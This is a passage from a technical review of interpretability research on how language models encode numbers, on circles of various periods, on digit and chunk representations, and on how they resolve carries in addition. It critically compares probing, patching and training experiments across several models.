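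The neuron analysis found a possible way to distinguish 42 from 142, which share a point on all four fitted circles. Many of the neurons affect the logits with a dominant period of 200, and the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle with that period. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this component may separate the numbers up to 99 from those above. However, they took the transform over the tokens 0 to 198, where the slowest measurable wave has a period of 199. A sudden step between 99 and 100 or a steady slope would also appear at that period. The period-200 component may therefore reflect the break at 100 rather than a fifth circle.

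### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for slightly different circles, one for each decimal digit. On the tens circle, a number's angle is 36° times its tens digit. They used circular probes, which map an activation linearly to a point on such a circle. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. They used Llama 3 8B, which needs two tokens for numbers from 1,000 on, and Mistral 7B, which uses one token per digit. In both models, they probed the activation at the number's last token.

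| Probe | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits in base 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Digits in base 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| Digits in base 7 | 8% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| One circle of period 2,000 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

A number counts as correct only if the probes get every digit right, and the averages cover layers 3 and up. So one set of linear maps is enough to read the digits of all three-digit numbers from circles. It is less clear whether two-digit numbers share those circles, because they make up only 5% of the sample. In Llama's second layer, a two-dimensional projection puts 0 to 99 on a separate half-circle, at the edge of a larger one for the whole range. This looks much like GPT-J's break.

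The failure of the single large circle is unsurprising because neighbouring numbers on it are only 0.18° apart. Such a circle could still exist and give a number's approximate size.

This method also makes it hard to tell a tens-digit circle from a true period-100 circle. The numbers from 40 to 49 share one point on a tens-digit circle and fill an arc of about 32° on a period-100 circle, but rounding assigns the whole arc to the digit 4, so without noise the probe would succeed on both. The difference matters for addition because 47 + 38 needs no carry on a period-100 circle, while on a tens-digit circle 4 and 3 give 7, and a carry from the units has to make it 8.

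The model's errors have the same digit-like pattern. Levy and Geva gave Llama 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals between 0 and 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight operands, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. Levy and Geva take this as evidence against a representation of the number's overall value, since noise in such a representation would mostly produce answers close to the correct one. GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of fifteen numbers.

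Circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 would produce this pattern too. If a readout adds up the cosines on all five, the right answer scores 5. A candidate off by 10 or 100 scores about 4.8, while one off by 1 scores only 2.1. The errors are therefore as consistent with a decimal encoding that continues past 99 as they are with separate digits.

They fit a straight line much less well. Levy and Geva asked Llama which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in just one digit. It was wrong in 6% of cases when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared positions on a line should make the fewest errors when the hundreds differ, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

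One experiment tested whether Llama uses the digit circles by giving it prompts of the form "375+0=" and reversing the activation of 375 along the two directions of one probe. This reversal is half a turn on the circle, so for the tens digit it should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. Across the numbers 0 to 999, the model gave the exact intended answer in 10% of cases for the tens and 15% for the units and the hundreds. About half of the answers were at least close, for instance with the intended digit changed but off by one. A random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, and a comparable shift along a line succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the output for three-digit numbers.

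The effect is weak, though, because Levy and Geva had to enlarge the reversed component by a factor of 19 to get it. They acknowledge that the model may hold other copies of the number, or may already have passed on some of the information before the layer where they intervened. Adding zero also only requires the model to reproduce a number, so the experiment doesn't test whether Llama combines angles when both operands are large. The best evidence for that above 99 is still the filtering experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which used operands up to 260 but tested a GPT-2-XL they had fine-tuned on addition.

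### Exact values from 0 to 999

If a model represents a number on enough circles, its exact value should be recoverable, not just its digits. Earlier attempts to recover it with linear probes had low accuracy, which Kadlčík and colleagues attribute to the probes. They studied the input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to its tokens before the first layer, in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

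Each number has only one embedding, so an ordinary classifier cannot learn to recognize a number missing from its training set. The sinusoidal probe avoids this problem by using a fixed table of sines and cosines at many frequencies for every number from 0 to 999. It learns to match embeddings to rows of the table, then identifies a new number by the row that fits best. It was almost always right on held-out numbers, and it did better than linear probes and a probe based on binary digits. It scored zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, so it isn't flexible enough to find numbers where there are none.

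The exception is OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings have little of the wave-like structure and on which the sinusoidal probe does poorly. Yet it got only 0.05% of the sums up to 499 + 499 wrong, a lower error rate than Llama 3 8B's. A model evidently doesn't need periodic input embeddings to add three-digit numbers accurately, although OLMo 2 32B could still form circular representations in its later layers.

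To connect what the probe can read to what the models use, Kadlčík and colleagues counted how many of each model's errors involved an operand that the probe had misread. For addition, the share was 21% to 41% in three OLMo 2 models and 1% to 8% in three Llama 3 models. Interpreting these shares requires knowing how often misread operands appear in all pairs, which one can work out for Llama 3 1B. For that model, the probe misread four numbers, 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 can occur in the addition problems, which use numbers from 1 to 499, and it appears in about 0.4% of all pairs but in 4.61% of the errors. In subtraction, with numbers up to 999, misread operands appear in about 0.6% of all pairs and 0.39% of the errors, so misreading is not linked to errors there.

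They then adjusted only the embeddings of these four numbers until the probe decoded them correctly. The error rate on sums involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is direct evidence that the wave pattern affects the output, but it covers four tokens in one small model, and they call its scale anecdotal.

In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern holds beyond the embeddings. They applied a stricter probe, in which each dimension has to be a single sine wave, to every layer of six models as the models processed numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical records. These sinusoidal probes recovered the value in more than 80% of cases in nearly every setting and in more than 90% in most. The weakest results came mostly from the first and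 last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others too, so the format changes little between layers. The study excluded models above 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't resolve the puzzle of OLMo 2 32B.

Štefánik and colleagues also tried to correct a model's wrong answers before it gave them, by mixing its activation with a vector that their probes decoded as the correct answer. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The later layers can therefore use a number supplied in this format, but the result does not show that the model computed its own answers on circles.

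### Spikes without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues support their warning about spectra with a theorem about the remainder groups of a period T, such as the ten groups of numbers that share a last digit. They write Φ for the total Fourier power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, ..., (T − 1)/T. For N numbers, the mean squared distance between the group averages and the overall average is exactly Φ/N. A spike therefore measures how far apart the group averages are, but does not measure how widely each group spreads around its own average.

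The first part of the theorem is that without any power, the group averages coincide, and a linear probe that depends on those averages can't do better than chance. Other linear probes sometimes can. For example, if the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are at positions −1, 0, 1 and 0, there is no power at period 2, but a cut at 0.5 sorts three of the four correctly into even and odd. Logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues use, would not find that cut. The second part is that power doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will succeed. However large Φ is, one can construct embeddings on which no linear classifier beats chance by more than a tiny margin.

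Their two-term construction can place the number n on a line at 5 times its last digit plus B times the number of complete tens. With B = 0.03, the numbers from 0 to 999 form ten separate clusters, and a linear probe classifies the last digit almost perfectly. With B = 31, the digits 0 to 9 repeat along the line. The probe can only divide the line into ten stretches, each containing all ten digits in about equal numbers, so its accuracy falls to about 11% while the spike stays the same.

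The LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained had a large spike but no readable remainders. Cutting it from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a transformer, raised the last-digit score from chance to 39 and the even-versus-odd score to 85, on the scale where 100 is perfect.

They also altered the text on which the 300-million-parameter transformer trained:

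| Training text | Score for n mod 10 |
| --- | --- |
| unchanged | 85.4 |
| at most eight numbers within reach of each other | 77.2 |
| context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| no number within reach of another | 45.0 |
| context cut to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| number sequences swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| every number redrawn at random by frequency | chance |

The spikes survived every one of these changes, even the last, which preserves only how often each number occurs. Readable remainders, however, depend on the context in which numbers appear in text. They also seem to help with arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the first and last of these models on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one with readable remainders learned much faster. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remainders, because a model trained on random numbers will also have failed to learn a great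 deal else about numbers.

Not every remainder is readable. In the unchanged transformer, the score was 96 for n mod 2 and 63.5 for n mod 5, but near chance for n mod 3, 7 and 9. Those are just the kind of periods that would extend the range of a code most cheaply, because they share no factor with 10. Larger pre-trained models do somewhat better:

| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
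| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | −10.4 | 98.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

These scores are for single-token numbers, up to 999 in all but GPT-2 XL. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model here with 671 billion parameters, also scores 95.4 for n mod 8. Together, the remainders mod 5, 7, 8 and 9 uniquely identify every number from 0 to 2,519, so its embeddings contain nearly all the information that a residue code for 0 to 999 would require. Nobody has tested whether the model uses this information as a residue code. In the other models, the readable periods mostly follow the decimal system.

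### The first numbers with several tokens

Fu and colleagues extended the probes to numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, and read the remainder from a middle layer at the last token. Llama-3-8B scored 99.1 for n mod 10, 98.5 for n mod 100 and 92.1 for n mod 1,000. GPT-2 XL scored 99.0 even for n mod 1,000. For n mod 7, all seven models were at chance.

The Llama results are limited evidence that the encoding continues past 99. Llama 3 splits a six-digit number into two three-digit tokens, so the last token already contains n mod 1,000, and 90% of the numbers up to 999,999 have six digits. The failure at modulus 7 is also ambiguous. The model may never combine the tokens into one value, but these models fail at n mod 7 even for single tokens. A probe for n mod 1,000 only has to separate a thousand groups, which need not lie on a circle.

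Information from earlier tokens reaches the last one. In Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues recovered the second-to-last group of digits with 99% accuracy from the activation at the last token. For numbers of more than three tokens, accuracy dropped quickly, and the group five places back was almost unreadable.

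## What do the circles encode when a number spans several tokens?

A model that reads 478,256 as the tokens 478 and 256 could use circles in two ways. It could combine the tokens into one value and place that value on a set of circles, so that a single rotation adds the whole number. Or it could keep separate circles for each three-digit chunk or each digit, and add piece by piece.

If a circle encodes the whole number, adding by rotation needs no carries. On a circle of period 1,000,000, 478,256 sits at 172.17216° and 123,951 at 44.62236°. The angles add up to 216.79452°, which is the angle of the correct sum, 602,207. Neighbouring numbers are only 0.00036° apart, so the model would also need circles with shorter periods to distinguish them. It would have to build each number's angle from two tokens as well. For 478,256, the token 478 contributes 172.08° and the token 256 only about 0.09°.

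The probes Fu and colleagues ran on long numbers don't show which method a model uses. Both methods would make n mod 10, 100 and 1,000 readable at the last token, and the probes' failure at n mod 7 has more than one possible explanation.

### Adding chunk by chunk

For three-digit chunks, Fu and colleagues describe piecewise addition with the formula

c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000

Here a_i, b_i and c_i are the chunks of the operands and the sum at position i, counted from the right starting at 0. The carry into that position, γ_i, is 0 or 1, and γ_0 is always 0. On a circle of period 1,000, where one step is 0.36°, the example works out like this before any carry:

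| Chunk | First operand | Second operand | Sum of the angles | Reading | Correct chunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| upper | 478 at 172.08° | 123 at 44.28° | 216.36° | 601 | 602 |
| lower | 256 at 92.16° | 951 at 342.36° | 434.52°, or 74.52° | 207 | 207 |

The lower chunk is correct. The operands add up to 1,207, and the circle drops the thousand, leaving the 207 that belongs in the last token. Wrapping around is a defect when a circle has to represent an entire number, but it is needed within a chunk. Longer numbers then require more chunks rather than longer periods, so the range limit of a single set of circles no longer applies.

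The upper chunk is one too low because the carry is missing. The carry should turn each of the upper chunk's circles by one more step, which is 0.36° on the period-1,000 circle, 36° on a period-10 circle and 180° on a period-2 circle. The lower chunk's final angle isn't enough to tell whether there was a carry, since 100 + 107 also ends at 74.52° and has none. Comparing sizes would be enough, because the lower chunk's result, 207, can be smaller than the 256 that was added only if the sum wrapped around, but circles represent size poorly. For chunks drawn at random from 0 to 999, a carry occurs almost exactly half the time, so rotation alone would get about half of the upper chunks wrong. A model that writes from left to right also needs the carry before it has written the lower chunk.

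### Models trained only on addition

Chunk-wise addition may be one reason circles form at all. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters from random weights, so the circles could not have come from earlier training on text. They trained some models on sums of numbers with 1 to 9 digits, each number taking up to three tokens. They trained others on all pairs of numbers that sum to at most 999, so that every operand and answer was a single token. For each task, they used two optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights), Muon and AdamW, with two random seeds each. Every run lasted 3 billion tokens. The single-token task has only about 500,000 different problems, so each one appeared about 1,000 times in a run.

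With both optimizers, accuracy on the multi-token task rose smoothly to nearly 100%, the embeddings developed sharp spikes at the decimal periods, and linear probes for n mod 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. A circular probe found the last digit of 84% of the test numbers.

The single-token models had no such regularity. With Muon, spikes appeared at frequencies unrelated to the decimal periods. With AdamW, one seed memorized the training problems and then suddenly began to solve unseen ones after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. The other seed never solved all the training problems. The linear probes stayed near chance, and the circular probe recovered 11% of last digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The successful AdamW run evidently learned to add without a readable last digit in its embeddings.

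Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to wrap-around. A sum that never exceeds 999 is the same modulo 1,000, modulo 1,111 or with no modulus, so the training data don't favour any period. But in multi-token sums, the lower chunks wrap at exactly 1,000. These models also use the same matrix to read number tokens and to score them as answers, so training on the answers directly changes the number embeddings.

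The two tasks also differ in that a model can memorize 500,000 problems but not all sums of nine-digit numbers. A further experiment addresses most of this objection. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that split numbers into three-digit chunks and one that kept most of them whole. Only the model with chunks developed the decimal spikes and readable remainders. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a vocabulary with a token for almost every six-digit number has about a thousand times as many number tokens, and each appears much less often in training.

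### Why periods 2, 5 and 10?

The formula explains why the periods should divide 1,000, but not which of its sixteen divisors should appear. Fu and colleagues argue that the task pushes up the Fourier power for period 1,000 and therefore also for each of its divisors, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. With 1,000 embeddings, the power they count for period 1,000 is all the variation among the embeddings, so a high value only shows that the embeddings differ. They could all lie on a single circle of period 1,000 and have no power at periods 2, 5 or 10.

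The experiment with other number bases is more informative. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in base 10, base 15 and base 16:

| Base | Remainders that probes could read | Prime factors of the base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | mod 2, 5 and 10 | 2 × 5 |
| 15 | mod 3, 5 and 15 | 3 × 5 |
| 16 | none | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 |

The change from base 10 to base 15 is good evidence that the numeral system determines the periods, since mod 3 became readable and mod 2 no longer was. The proposed explanation for base 16 relies on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a decimal digit into independent remainders mod 2 and mod 5. Sixteen has no such split because it is not a product of two smaller numbers without a common factor, so a model may have too little incentive to learn the smaller remainders.

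There are several problems with this explanation:

- Networks learn circles for moduli that don't split at all. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues did so for 113, which is prime, and those of Zhong and colleagues for 59.
- Base 16 also has smaller problems that a model can solve separately. Whether a sum is even depends only on whether the operands are even, in any even base. What base 16 lacks is a set of smaller remainders that together identify the digit, since the remainders mod 2 and mod 4 already follow from the remainder mod 8.
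- The theorem gives the wrong periods for three-digit decimal chunks. It splits 1,000 into 8 and 125, not into 2 and 5.
- It doesn't explain why the undivided remainders mod 10 and mod 15 became readable when mod 16 did not.

A model could also represent hexadecimal digits on a circle with 16 points and still fail some of the probes. Even and odd digits alternate around such a circle, so no straight line separates them, and only a probe for n mod 16 would find the circle. The coprime account also relies on only one base for which the probes failed. Testing bases 9, 11 and 12 would check it properly, because it predicts no readable remainders for bases 9 and 11, but readable remainders mod 3, 4 and 12 for base 12.

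### Circuits for single digits

Pre-trained models seem to work on single digits, even when a token holds three. Levy and Geva found separate digit circles in Llama 3 8B, but they only tested whether the model uses them to repeat a number. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied how such models compute a sum. They gave Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B addition and subtraction problems in which every operand and result had three digits and was a single token. In the main experiments, no column needed a carry.

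To find neurons that respond to one decimal place, they grouped the prompts by the two digits at that place. For the units, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 belong together because both contain 7 + 1. They then gave every MLP neuron a Fisher score:

F = Σ n_c (m_c − m)² / Σ n_c s_c²

The sums run over the digit pairs c. Pair c occurs in n_c prompts, and the neuron's activation over those prompts has mean m_c and variance s_c². The mean over all prompts is m. A high score means the activation varies a lot between digit pairs and little within a pair. The neurons that score above a threshold form the circuit for that place.

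Next, they swapped activations between two prompts. Take 123 + 456 = 579 as the base and 123 + 562 = 685 as the source. If the three circuits work independently, then copying the units circuit's activations from the source should change the answer to 575. Copying the tens circuit should give 589, and copying the hundreds circuit 679. In Llama 3 8B, they copied activations at the last token in layers 15 to 24. This is how often the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number, over 200 pairs of prompts that differ in the second operand:

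| Model | Task | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These rates are far too high for chance, but they come from the best of seven thresholds. The circuits are also less separate than their name suggests. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units circuit in Llama 3 8B on addition, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. Only 31 of those points went to the intended answer. Another 11 went to the answer with both the tens and the units from the source, and about 30 went to numbers that no mixture of the two sums can produce. In the 70B model, the original answer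 lost much less probability, so a large part of the computation there probably lies outside the neurons they swapped.

The three addition circuits are also very large, together containing an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues needed only 28 neurons in one layer to describe how Llama-3.1-8B adds smaller numbers. The two figures are compatible because a Fisher score picks out every neuron that varies with a digit pair, whether or not the answer depends on it.

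In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues paired a base problem, such as 347 + 231 = 578, with a source problem such as 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. Copying the units circuit from source to base could give 572, if only the last digit changed, or 582, if the carry was also added to the tens. Across 200 such pairs, the answer without the carry gained much more probability. The same happened with carries from the tens to the hundreds. The circuits therefore seem to supply the digit without the carry, as a rotation on a digit circle would.

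This result is also evidence for digit circles rather than circles for the whole three-digit number. If the model had circles with periods 10, 100 and 1,000, and the swap changed only the smallest, the other two would still point to 578. The expected answer would then be 582, the nearest number that ends in 2. With whole-number circles, the version with the carry should therefore be the expected answer in roughly half of such problems, but it did much worse than that.

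The work by Baeumel and colleagues is weaker evidence for rotation, because they didn't fit circles and there are only 100 pairs of digits, few enough for a lookup table. In a small exploratory analysis, they found a neuron in the units circuit that responds to even results, which is a period-2 feature. They also found a neuron in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999, but this is consistent with almost any method of addition.

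### Four stages in Llama 3

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, followed the computation through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training a separate linear probe on the last prompt token at each layer. The paper divides it into four stages:

1. The model recognizes the form of the problem. A probe that Yan trained on two-digit numbers to distinguish a + b, b + a and a + a, with a larger than b, also worked almost perfectly on four-digit numbers by layer 14.
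2. Carries and sums become readable. Probes for a carry in the units, tens or hundreds improved from around layer 14 and reached nearly 100% by layer 19. Probes for the sum rose sharply around layer 16 and levelled off at about the same point.
3. The separate digits of the sum become readable, with high and stable accuracy only after about layer 28.
4. The model settles on its output. With the logit lens, the correct answer first ranked top between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

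The second stage fits the other evidence well. Baeumel and colleagues found that operand information reaches the last token in layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues placed the addition in layer 18.

The order of the second and third stages is less certain. The apparent order suggests that the model forms the whole sum before breaking it into digits, which would count against digit circuits. But the probes for the sum only had to distinguish ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit, so they were really units-digit probes. They also had 400 examples for each value, while the dataset for the digit probes contained 1,000 problems in total. The digits may appear at a later layer because their probes had a harder task and less training data.

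Yan acknowledges that all this evidence is correlational. It also provides little information about numbers with several tokens, since almost all the probes used sums that fit in one. Llama 3 does add longer numbers correctly most of the time, with an accuracy of 99.7% on three-digit problems and 95.5%, 93.2% and 95.3% on problems with four, five and six digits.

### Collating and aligning digits

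A digit's angle depends on how many digits follow it, which is why models with single-digit tokens would need the extra collating step that Kantamneni and Tegmark expected. On a period-100 circle, the 4 in 47 contributes 144° and the 7 contributes 25.2°, which together give the correct 169.2°. The same token 4 contributes 14.4° in 34 and four full turns in 472, which leave the angle unchanged. A model that reads from left to right hasn't processed the following digits when it reaches the 4, so it has to collate the digits at a later position, after the number has ended.

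Separate digit circles avoid this, since a 4 can keep the same angle in every place. But then the model has to align the operands. In 347 + 23, the 2 lines up with the 4, even though the 2 is the first digit of its number and the 4 is the second. Models with three-digit tokens can face the same problem. If a tokenizer cuts from the left, 1,234 becomes 123 and 4, while 56,789 becomes 567 and 89. The 123 then stands for 1,230 and the 567 for 56,700, so adding the two tokens' angles gives nothing useful. The formula for chunks applies directly to the tokens only when both numbers are cut at the same decimal places. This may be one reason for a model with three-digit tokens to track single digits, which it can regroup. Even large models sometimes misalign long operands.

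Gemma 2 9B seems to align the operands' digits rather than collate them into whole numbers. In a three-digit problem, it has to write the hundreds digit first. Baeumel and colleagues found that at this step, 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each of the later layers respond to the hundreds digits of the operands. A tens circuit is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks drastically, and no neuron passed the threshold for the units. If the model had first assembled each operand and then rotated the whole number, the units digits should have had some detectable effect. Instead, it seems to compute the digit it needs next and check the place below, probably for a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark were right that such a model needs a different procedure, but that procedure doesn't seem to include assembling the whole number.

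Models that split numbers into several tokens still represent individual digits on circles. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a Gemma model with single-digit tokens, the representations form clear clusters for each digit, arranged in a circle in the deeper layers. Digit circles also don't depend entirely on how a number is written. Levy and Geva's probes for Llama 3 8B, which weren't trained on number words, were correct for 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty" in the best layer.

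*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) examined the multiplication mistakes of Qwen3.5-2B, which reads and writes single digits. Of the model's 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% were still correctly even or odd, compared with about 44% expected by chance. A period-2 circle for the whole number can't explain this, because it only shows whether the units digit is even. The pattern hints at a period-2 circle for the tens digit itself, which would explain it if the circle stayed readable when the model lost the exact digit. However, the paper looked only at answers, not activations. The effect was much weaker in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, and absent in Gemma-4-E2B, which also reads single digits.

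## How do models handle carries, and why do long carry chains fail?

Applying a carry is a rotation, because it turns a digit's circle by one more step. Finding out whether there is a carry is not. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, describe addition with two formulas for each decimal place, where t is the column sum and c is the incoming carry:

digit = (t + c) mod 10

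outgoing carry = ⌊(t + c)/10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. As with chunks, the final angle on a digit's circle gives the digit but not the carry, which is the number of full turns.

A circle of period 20 would preserve the carry. Two digits and an incoming carry add up to at most 19, so the totals from 0 to 9 lie on one half of that circle and the totals from 10 to 19 on the other. To tell the halves apart, the network would still need a threshold whose output jumps from 0 to 1 between 9 and 10, which are only 18° apart on the circle.

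### Columns that create, pass on or stop a carry

When two numbers are added, a column whose digits sum to 10 or more creates a carry, whatever comes in from the right. A sum of 8 or less stops any incoming carry, and a sum of exactly 9 passes it on. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the units create a carry and the tens and hundreds pass it on, so the leading 1 depends on the units digits. Changing 448 to 444 gives 999, which differs from 1003 in every digit.

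The same distinction applies to three-digit chunks, with 999 in place of 9. For random operands, the probabilities are:

| | Creates a carry | Passes it on | Stops it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One digit | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Three-digit chunk | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.4995 |

A carry created in the lowest chunk crosses the next one in about 1 of 2,000 random problems, and crosses two chunks in about 1 of 2 million. A test of 1,000 random nine-digit sums will often contain no carry that crosses a chunk, and a model that failed only in these cases would still get about 99.95% of random problems right. The nearly perfect accuracy of the transformers that Fu and colleagues trained on sums of up to nine digits is therefore weak evidence that they can pass a carry through a whole chunk. These cases are just as rare in random training data, so training on it does little to teach a model to handle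 them.

### Small transformers that resolve long chains

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that was trained only on addition and processed each digit in a separate stream. It reached 99% accuracy but struggled with rare problems in which one carry causes another. For example, it got 45 + 46 right but answered 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1,001. The tens digit included the carry from the units, but the hundreds digit missed the resulting carry from the tens.

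Two-layer networks can split addition between their layers. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer then determines which positions need a carry, and the final MLP adds it. Small models that write their answers token by token worked the same way, and Kruthoff found suggestive evidence of this method in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

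Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both. Their early models failed on long chains. The deepest chains occur in only about 0.03% of random ten-digit problems, so they enriched 60% of the training data with rare cases. For addition, they changed some digits in one operand so that those columns added up to 9. Of the 46 networks, 29 then made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions. The added hard cases sped up training, but the loss fell substantially only when the network also had at least two layers and three attention heads.

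From these networks, Quirke and colleagues derived a method that resolves carries from left to right. It gives each column one of three states: 1 if it creates a carry, 0 if it stops one, and U, for uncertain, if the sum is 9. Two neighbouring states combine by a simple rule:

combined state = the right-hand state if the left-hand state is U, and the left-hand state otherwise

For 555 + 448, the column states from left to right are uncertain (U), U and 1. The first two combine to U, and U combined with 1 gives 1, so the answer starts with a 1. In a chain of any length, the first column that isn't uncertain determines the final carry. This method doesn't require measuring how close a sum is to a threshold.

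An automated search found the required components in all 27 accurate networks that could add. In the four networks that Quirke and colleagues examined most closely, swapping the carry that decided a digit changed only that digit. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the output digit switched abruptly. Transformers can therefore learn exact carries. But these are specialized networks with about 10 million parameters, and Quirke and colleagues do not claim that general language models work the same way.

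Carries are larger in multiplication than in addition, reaching 30 in products of two four-digit numbers. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to write such products directly. Placing a space between the digits raised the share of fully correct answers from 1% to 89% in the best of three runs, though they also had to increase the share of training problems with many carries, which are rare in uniform samples. The network holds the incoming carry as an angle on a ring at the space just before an answer digit, a position with no digit of its own.

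To test whether the network uses this ring, Satariyan and colleagues paired problems that had different carries, 5 in one and 10 in the other, but nearly always the same column sum. For one of the middle digits, copying the activation at this single position after the fifth of six layers changed the digit to match the other carry in 84% of cases. A periodic encoding can apparently hold a carry once the network has computed it. But the patch may instead have transferred the column total that includes the carry, since the test can't distinguish the two when the column sums are equal. Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one, which could come from a slightly wrong carry or from a small error in position on the digit circle.

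### A lookahead of one digit

General-purpose language models write the leading digit first, so they need each carry before they have written the lower columns that produce it. Baeumel and colleagues propose that these models look only at the next lower column. In their account, if that column's sum determines the carry whatever the columns further right contain, the model uses that carry. If two carries are still possible, it picks one at random.

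In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, or 14 with a carry from the units. Either way, the hundreds receive a carry of 1. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, or 10 with a carry, so the rule gives a carry of 0 or 1 at random, and the answer starts with 3 or 4. With four operands, the carry from the units can be as large as 3, so more column sums are ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3.

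Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule would get the leading digit of a two-operand sum right 97.4% of the time. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both read and write numbers one digit at a time, on 5,000 sums of two numbers from 100 to 899. Gemma got the leading digit right 97.1% of the time and Mistral 94.6%. With one solved example in the prompt, these figures rose to 98.0% and 97.5%.

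The close match is partly a coincidence. The calculation treats all column sums from 0 to 18 as equally likely, but with random digits a sum of 9 is the most common and occurs 10% of the time, not the assumed 5.3% (1 in 19). Correcting this reduces the predicted accuracy to 95%. For k operands, k − 1 of the ten possible last digits of a column sum leave the carry undetermined, so the corrected prediction for up to ten operands is 1 − (k − 1)/20, which falls by five percentage points with each extra operand.

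The predictions and the measured accuracies for the hundreds digit, without a solved example, compare as follows:

| Operands | Rule, as published | Rule, with true frequencies | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
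| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |

The rule roughly fits the decline in accuracy up to five operands, but beyond that the models do much worse than it predicts. Baeumel and colleagues suspect the models saw few sums that long in training. Carries can't explain the whole decline. The units digit never receives a carry, yet with four operands Gemma got it right only 58.3% of the time and Mistral 64.0%. Some of these errors may follow from a wrong digit earlier in the answer, but units errors were far more common than errors in the hundreds digit.

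A more specific test used five sets of 100 two-operand sums, each with a different carry pattern. The table shows how often the leading digit was right:

| Pattern | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens create a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9 and pass on a carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
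| Tens add up to 9, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

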